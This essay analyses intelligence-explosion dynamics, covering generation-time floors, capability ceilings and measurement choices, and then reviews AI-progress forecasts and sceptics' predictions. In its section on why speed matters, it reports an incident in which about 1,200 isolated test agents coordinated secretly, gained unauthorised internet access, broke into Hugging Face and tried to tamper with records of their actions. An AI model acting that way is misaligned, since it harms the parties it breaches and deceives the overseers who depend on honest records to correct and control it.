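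Ord illustrates the effect of shrinking rounds with a simplified version of an argument by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. In this argument, AI systems take over the research that makes computers faster, so each doubling of speed halves the time until the next. The doublings take 2, 1, ½ years and so on, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 argument, so computers would become infinitely fast after four years. If every doubling took two years instead, computers would be only four times as fast after four years and would never become infinitely fast.

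Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, modelled growth with smooth equations, assuming that the cost of computing halved every four years. He started from the point where AI systems equalled the whole community of computer scientists. If people then spent a tenth of the cost of that AI workforce on more machines each year, the equations reached an "infinity point" after about 11 years. Spending ten times as much shortened this to 4.6 years. Solomonoff didn't expect growth to become infinite, because an infinity in science usually means that the equations have stopped being valid, but he thought at least 100-fold growth in those 11 years was very likely.

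Ord proves that a loop made of separate rounds reaches infinite capability in finite time if and only if it meets two conditions. Let Tₙ be the length of round n and Aₙ the capability at the end of it.

1. The generation times add up to a finite total: T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … < ∞.
2. Capability grows without bound: Aₙ eventually passes every finite level.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. If the first fails, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and if the second fails, even infinitely many rounds can't get past some ceiling.

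Two of Ord's examples show that the theorem is a poor guide to how dramatic a loop would be. In one, round n takes 1/n as long as the first round, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, but the loop never reaches infinity because its rounds don't shrink fast enough. In the other, round n takes 1/n^1.01 as long as the first and adds only 1/n to A. This loop reaches infinity after about 100 times the length of the first round, but its first 270 million or so rounds add only 20 to A.

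### A floor of three months

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. The most obvious obstacle is training time. Chan and colleagues report that the training run for a leading model can take three months or more.

If each run takes at least three months, a loop that doubled software quality in every round would achieve at most a 16-fold gain in a year. If software already doubles every 4.5 months, as in the earlier 17-month example, it gains about sixfold a year, and the loop's four doublings a year would be only 1.5 times as fast. To fit ten years of progress at the 4.5-month pace into one year of three-month rounds, each new model would need a 100-fold improvement in software.

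This isn't impossible, because AI researchers could keep working during a training run and put everything they found into the next one. But they would have to find much more per round, and *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) notes that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily shorten the next one. They would also be short of new evidence. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, observes that speeding up an agent but not its surroundings gives it fewer observations and more time to think about each one. To a researcher who thought 100 times as fast as a person, a three-month run would seem to last 25 years.

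Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates how much the delay limits a loop. His model has a reproduction number R, like the one for a disease. If R is above 1, a small extra improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle. However much research a company does, the effect of that improvement can't grow faster than a rate of

ln R / τ,

where τ is the time an improvement takes to come back as better research. If R is 2 and τ is six months, the effect can at most double every six months. More chips or researchers would bring the loop closer to this limit, but to go beyond it at the same R the company would have to shorten the cycle.

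#### Shorter training runs

A company can use a twofold gain in training efficiency to train a better model, or to train an equally good one in half the time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this tradeoff to estimate how much retraining would slow the loop. Its best guess is that software has to double about five times before research goes twice as fast. One more doubling would halve the training time as well, so the whole loop would run twice as fast after six doublings instead of five, and acceleration would take only about 20% longer.

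Forethought's simple simulation gives a much larger delay. It starts with AI doing all the research and software already improving about ten times as fast as today. The table shows how many months pass before software progress in the simulation becomes infinite.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
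| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The two results differ because the first assumes that companies have already been shortening their training runs, while in the simulation research speeds up when runs are still long. Training times would therefore slow a sudden start to full automation more than a gradual one. Forethought calls this a rough note, and by Ord's argument the infinities can't be real, because training times would hit a floor. So the comparison between the columns is more useful than the dates.

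#### Improving a model without retraining it

The loop could also avoid most of the wait by improving an existing model. Developers can give it better tools and scaffolding, make it cheaper to run, or continue its post-training. Some of these rounds are very short, since an agent can rewrite its own scaffolding in seconds.

Ord doubts that the shortest rounds could take the loop far, because the gains from better scaffolding soon run out if the model stays the same. Reinforcement learning looks more promising, since it changes the model itself and a company can repeat it without training a new model from scratch. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far models can improve without full retraining, which could determine whether a round takes weeks or months.

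### From human speed to a plateau

If generation times have a floor and capability has a ceiling, Ord thinks an explosion might go through these phases:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at roughly its old pace.
2. AI takes over more and more of the work. Rounds get shorter, so the growth rate itself rises.
3. AI does everything and rounds can't get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
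4. Capability approaches its ceiling and levels off.

Only the second phase is faster than exponential. Economic history may contain similar changes from one steady rate to another. Hutter quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who estimated that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. But Ord cites other work that fits population growth over the last million years to a single curve heading for infinity, so the same history can support either pattern.

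The phases depend on the ceiling, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose every round doubles software quality. The first round takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of half a month. The loop reaches that minimum after 21 rounds and 40 months, when software is about two million times as good as at the start. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, growth stops before the third phase begins. If it is ten quadrillion (10^16) times, growth at machine speed continues for another 16 months.

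#### How high the ceilings are

Ord lists several things that could stop the rise:

- The limits of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments, and it could still lose an unbalanced game or fail to predict a chaotic system.
- The supply of matter and energy. The solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
- The type of hardware. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
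- The type of algorithm. The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same compute.
- Training data, especially about things that people rarely put into words, though Forethought doubts that a shortage of data would stop the acceleration.
- Flaws in the AI system that starts the loop, which could stop it before any of the other limits.

Nobody has measured how high any of these limits is for AI research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that once AI has automated AI research, efficiency could still improve by a factor of between 10^6 and 10^16. At the recent growth rate of about tenfold a year, that amounts to 6 to 16 years of progress. This range is an input to a simulation, so it isn't evidence that so much improvement is possible. But it shows how much depends on the limit. One of the slower loops described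 earlier needed a 130,000-fold improvement in software before progress became ten times as fast, which is possible even at the low end of the range. Another needed a three-trillion-fold improvement, which is possible only if the limit is much higher.

Hutter approaches the question from theory. In noughts and crosses, perfect play is easy to learn, and nothing can beat it. Perfect play also exists in chess, but computing it is infeasible, so programs can only get closer to it. Hutter helped to develop a general measure of intelligence, based on how well an agent achieves goals across all computable environments, and this measure has a maximum too. No real computer can reach it, and nobody knows how far below it people are. He thinks people are probably far below it, since there is no good reason to suppose human brains are near the top. That seems right, but we can infer little from it about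 how much of the distance better software could cover on today's chips.

A ceiling might also be hard to detect early. In the standard equation for growth that levels off, the growth rate is k(1 − A/K), where k is the initial rate, A is the current level and K is the ceiling. Growth is only 1% slower at a hundredth of the ceiling and 10% slower at a tenth.

In Burtsev's model, research gets harder as an approach nears its limit, and this eventually ends the self-amplifying period. A new type of AI system could raise the limit and start another such period. The loop might then run in several bursts, separated by searches for the next type of system.

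### Why the choice of measure matters

Whether capability reaches infinity can depend entirely on how someone measures it. Hutter's example is a chess program whose skill, on a scale where perfect play is 1, rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a year, with no explosion. But if I is the program's skill on that scale, someone could just as well measure 1/(1 − I), which is 10 at I = 0.9, 100 at I = 0.99, and infinite when the program plays perfectly.

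METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, could behave in the same way. An agent that makes a fatal mistake in 1% of the hours it works will last 100 hours on average. At 0.1%, it will last 1,000 hours. Raising its hourly reliability by just one percentage point, from 99% to 100%, would therefore increase its average time between failures from 100 hours to infinity.

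An infinite time horizon would mean only that a system had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks in the test. Ord notes that the system might still learn slowly or lack creativity, and that other systems might solve much harder problems. An infinite horizon also wouldn't necessarily shorten the next round of AI development, because time horizon measures the length of the tasks a system can complete, not how fast it works.

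Some changes of scale can affect whether progress looks exponential or linear, as with Elo ratings, but not whether it reaches infinity. If a quantity reaches infinity on a certain date, its logarithm does so on the same date.

### What short-run measurements can show

AI capability would not necessarily become infinite even if its percentage growth rose every month. Suppose a trusted measure of capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If growth kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would be finite at every point, though about 310 times as high after a year and 80 million times as high after two.

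More data of the same kind wouldn't settle the question, because Ord's conditions concern the whole endless series of rounds, and any finite number of them is consistent with both outcomes. A loop that looks weak now could strengthen later, and one that is accelerating could reach its minimum generation time next year. Measurements showing that E is above 1 are evidence for an explosion, though Ord considers them limited. He recommends also tracking how E changes and how far generation times can fall, and suggests that governments might require leading companies to report how long their rounds take.

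It can even be hard to tell whether a loop is amplifying itself. Burtsev shows that progress looks ordinary when R has only just passed 1, and that a company that spends heavily can progress very fast with R below 1. Measurements at a single company can also mislead, because several companies that each have an R below 1 can together form a network with an R above 1 if improvements pass between them easily enough.

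The threshold may not be the most important thing to measure. Burtsev compared scenarios that differed only in the strength of the feedback. He placed human-level AI and far more capable AI at arbitrary points on his scale. Without feedback, getting from one to the other took 72 years. Feedback that never brought R up to 1 cut this to 53 years. It took 12 years when R rose slightly above 1 for a while and fell back before AI reached human level, and less than six months with the strongest feedback. Burtsev chose the inputs for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. But although none of the scenarios goes to infinity, they would leave people with very different amounts of time to react.

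### Why speed matters without infinity

A steady tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of AI progress, at the old pace, every year. A law that took two years to pass would come into force after 20 years' worth of progress. A company three months behind its rival would be 30 months' worth of progress behind, which might give the leader a decisive advantage.

People would also have less time to find faults. Ord worries that larger jumps between models would remove the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones, and that a single AI system with bad aims could corrupt all its successors. In an incident disclosed in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be taking cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet, broke into the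 AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. An independent investigation was published the following month. If AI progress had been ten times faster, that month could have left the models it described as outdated as most of a year would at the current pace.

In 1985, Solomonoff recognized that people would have trouble adapting to such rapid progress. He imagined a scientific community 100 times as large presenting people with a century of advances, including relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear bombs and computers, in a single year. He added that people had used nuclear energy badly even after having decades to think about it.

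One reply is that AI would speed up safety work too. Anthropic's agents have beaten human researchers on one safety problem with a clear score, and in cybersecurity, AI systems can find weaknesses and repair them at the same speed. This is a good reply where attack and defence are both digital, although organisations may still be slow to install the repairs. It is weaker where people need time to judge whether a safety method works, because faster AI doesn't give them more time.

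Another reply is that physical work won't keep pace. New drugs need trials, new materials need supply chains, and regulators need time to approve them, so even vastly superhuman AI might not transform the world very quickly. That would delay many of the dangers, but also the defences against them. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by copying itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient.

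## How predictions have changed as systems improved

Many arguments about intelligence explosions are older than the systems people now apply them to, so events have tested some of the predictions on both sides. In 1965 I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. He was wrong about the date, but that doesn't count against his argument about what such a machine would do, since nobody has built one. Similarly, a later forecaster's wrong date or a sceptic's failed example doesn't always refute the argument it came with.

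### How suddenly AI would improve

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson spent weeks debating the plausibility of an intelligence explosion on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought general intelligence might depend on a few deep insights, and that a small project that found them could build an AI that rewrote itself and far surpassed the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. Hanson thought intelligence depended more on a huge stock of knowledge and specialised tools, so he expected many firms to improve gradually while trading and copying each other's advances. He also thought simulated human brains would probably come first.

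Hanson was closer to the truth about the industry, since leading models come from several companies with thousands of staff and billions of dollars' worth of chips. In November 2026, the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were within three percentage points of each other on every version of ARC-AGI. Yudkowsky better predicted the technology. One general design, the transformer, handles text, images and code, and AlphaZero surpassed the best human players without training on human games. Simulated brains are still far off, and neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky expected models to get their knowledge by predicting ordinary text.

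Their main disagreement was about what happens once AI can do AI research by itself, which it can't do yet. Years of gradual progress are evidence against a leap from a weak system straight to a superhuman one, but they give little evidence about a leap from a system as good as the best researchers.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for gradual change in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He wrote that before anyone builds an AI with enormous effects, someone will have built a slightly worse one with slightly smaller effects. An AI that could do half of a researcher's job would be very valuable, so companies wouldn't wait for one that could do all of it. This prediction has held up well. AI agents were writing most of Anthropic's code and speeding up its research while people still chose nearly all the projects.

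Christiano also made a testable economic prediction. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, whereas the world economy grows by about 3% a year and takes over 20 years to double. If an intelligence explosion began next year and transformed the economy almost at once, this prediction would be wrong, even though Christiano described the run-up accurately.

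### Forecasts of different events

More recent forecasts come with probabilities and dates, which makes them look easy to compare. But they concern different events.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as an early formal model of AI takeoff, forecast how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. His median was about three years, which could be right whether that period starts in 2027 or 2040.

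METR (2025) surveyed eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in general forecasting. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. When asked to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters raised their median to 18%, while the experts' median barely changed, to 20.5%.

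The last two-year period that could count starts around January 2027, and it would qualify if progress ran at twice the old rate in 2027 and four times the old rate in 2028. METR later found that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, which is therefore compatible with either outcome. METR also used a different baseline and measure.

In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance at 60% or more that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he gave 30% for 2027. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he describes telling a system to make a better version of itself and the system doing so on its own.

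Clark based this on public evidence, including some that showed AI's limits. In one test, AI agents had to give small language models further training. The resulting models scored 25 to 28%, against 51% for versions that human experts had trained. Clark also wrote in May that AI couldn't yet invent radical new ideas, though he doubted that automating AI research would require them. By October an OpenAI model had produced the strange new code in the Unique Games proof, so his claim that AI couldn't invent such ideas no longer held, at least in mathematics.

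The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts for a still broader event, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). To qualify, a system would have to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050.

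| Source of forecast | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI goes from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them | Takes about three years |
| METR, August 2025 | Six years' growth in effective compute happens in two, before 2029 | 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI could build its own successor without people by the end of 2028 | At least 60% |
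| Forecasting Research Institute, May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Clark's prediction could come true without progress speeding up, if the AI took as long to build its successor as people would have. Progress could also triple in speed while people still chose the research projects. That would be the event METR asked about, but it might not fulfill Clark's prediction. Neither event would mean that AI could do every office job.

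### The changing dates of *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a detailed scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. For example, someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the rest over the following decades can have a median in the 2030s.

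Newspapers later compared the old most likely year with new medians, which made the authors' change of mind look larger than it was. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* sets out the medians of two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
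| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Even this record mixes events. One of Kokotajlo's forecasts from 2023, for example, was about the automation of 99% of remote jobs.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They later raised that estimate to about 75%. Meanwhile, forecasts were already moving earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

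A much larger revision followed METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The term refers roughly to AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

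They calculate from METR's figures that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave an under 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. They had moved their predicted dates later during 2025 and had become too cautious.

The new dates depend heavily on METR's report, even though it gives a wide range of estimates and much of it is redacted. They also depend on the method. Extending the trend in how much Anthropic's staff say AI helps them gives mid-2028, while the group's full model, adjusted to fit METR's result, gives February 2027. The median has moved by years within months, which is a sign of how little anyone knows, but Kokotajlo and Lifland deserve credit for publishing dates that others can check.

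METR's report offers some support for an early date. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of AI. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's central estimate of 1.9 is too close to the threshold to establish whether Anthropic has crossed it.

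### Errors in both directions

Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast AI progress in 2025, which might have taken METR's 50% time horizon to eight hours by August. When that didn't happen, he wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he thought AGI before 2029 was substantially less likely. But the best models reached about six hours by the end of the year and 12 hours early in 2026, so the eight-hour milestone was only about half a year late. AI also seems to have sped up research in 2026 more than Greenblatt expected.

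The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made the opposite error and underestimated progress. In April and May 2026, its experts predicted that the best 80% time horizon would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. METR had already measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

Anthropic has predicted extremely powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that this forecast will have clearly proved wrong by the middle of that year. It instead predicts that by early 2027 agents will succeed more often than not at tasks that take a research engineer a full day. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours, so the date in this more modest forecast could also be slightly too early.

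A missed benchmark forecast isn't necessarily strong evidence about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI points out that someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to what matters can expect AGI to arrive late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks.

### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

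Seventeen interviewees described a similar path, in which AI gets very good at coding and then takes over more and more of the research. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, most often about a shortage of compute.

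The clearest split was between company researchers and academics. Most company researchers thought small improvements would be enough to automate AI research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. Company researchers said they had watched objections fail one after another. Both groups have relevant experience, but each also has a reason to be biased. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and some sceptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress.

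The interviews are more useful for understanding the range of views than for estimating how common each one is. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the researchers found many of them through papers on the subject or personal recommendations.

A year later, the paper by Chan and colleagues drew its 22 authors from both sides of this divide. They include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the academic AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, the philosopher Hilary Greaves and the economist Anton Korinek. They agree that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and that preliminary evidence suggests an intelligence explosion is possible. This makes it hard to dismiss the idea as marketing or one small community's view. But people who disagreed had no reason to sign, so the author list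 isn't evidence of a consensus.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or plateau. It warns that new data may not resolve the disagreement, because people start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

### What the sceptics got wrong and what still stands

A sceptic who replaces a failed prediction with a new one is sometimes moving the goalposts. But if the sceptic's original statement already contained the later objection, the failed prediction was only an example of it.

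In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no language model could learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. His broader objection was that text is a poor source of knowledge about the physical world, and that AI needs to learn an internal model of the world from richer data. He still held this view in November 2025, when he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company to build AI that learns this way. Correct answers about tables don't refute his broader objection, and neither do mathematical proofs, which require no physical knowledge. However, a software-driven intelligence explosion might not require much physical knowledge either.

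In March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Its forecast of stalled progress was wrong. Marcus also argued that neural networks were unreliable and needed to be combined with systems that follow explicit rules. The mathematical results of 2026 partly support that argument, since many of them relied on Lean to catch errors, although neural networks supplied the ideas.

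Marcus also made predictions that are easier to score. In May 2022 he listed five things that he thought AI would be unable to do in 2029, including working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen and translating any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. His prediction about proofs looks close to failing, because models have already produced formal versions of very difficult ones. His prediction about cooking could remain correct for longer because the task depends on robots.

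François Chollet has changed his mind most visibly. In 2024 he argued that making language models larger wouldn't enable them to adapt to new problems. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and Chollet called it a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. He also predicted that o3 would score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, and the released version scored about 3%. But leading models passed 90% on that test in 2026. He may still be right that size alone wasn't enough, since developers also added reinforcement learning and long reasoning. The ARC-AGI puzzles don't test his 2017 argument that bottlenecks restrain self-improving systems, and a brief speedup at Anthropic would be compatible with that argument.

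Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will take decades to transform the economy because people and organisations adopt new methods slowly. They had also helped create CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce published research. Clark notes that one of its creators declared it solved in December 2025, 15 months after its release. This shows how quickly AI can improve at a research skill, but the essay was about adoption, and Kapoor's later shadow evaluations tested whole projects instead of reproduction.

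METR's 2025 survey suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's objection could hold even if AI progress sped up greatly. Superforecasters and experts estimated the chances of four extreme social outcomes, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5% for each outcome, while the experts' was above 18%. The gap didn't close even when they supposed that AI progress became three or ten times as fast. Fast progress inside AI companies therefore wouldn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, but world output doubling in four years, as in Christiano's test, would.
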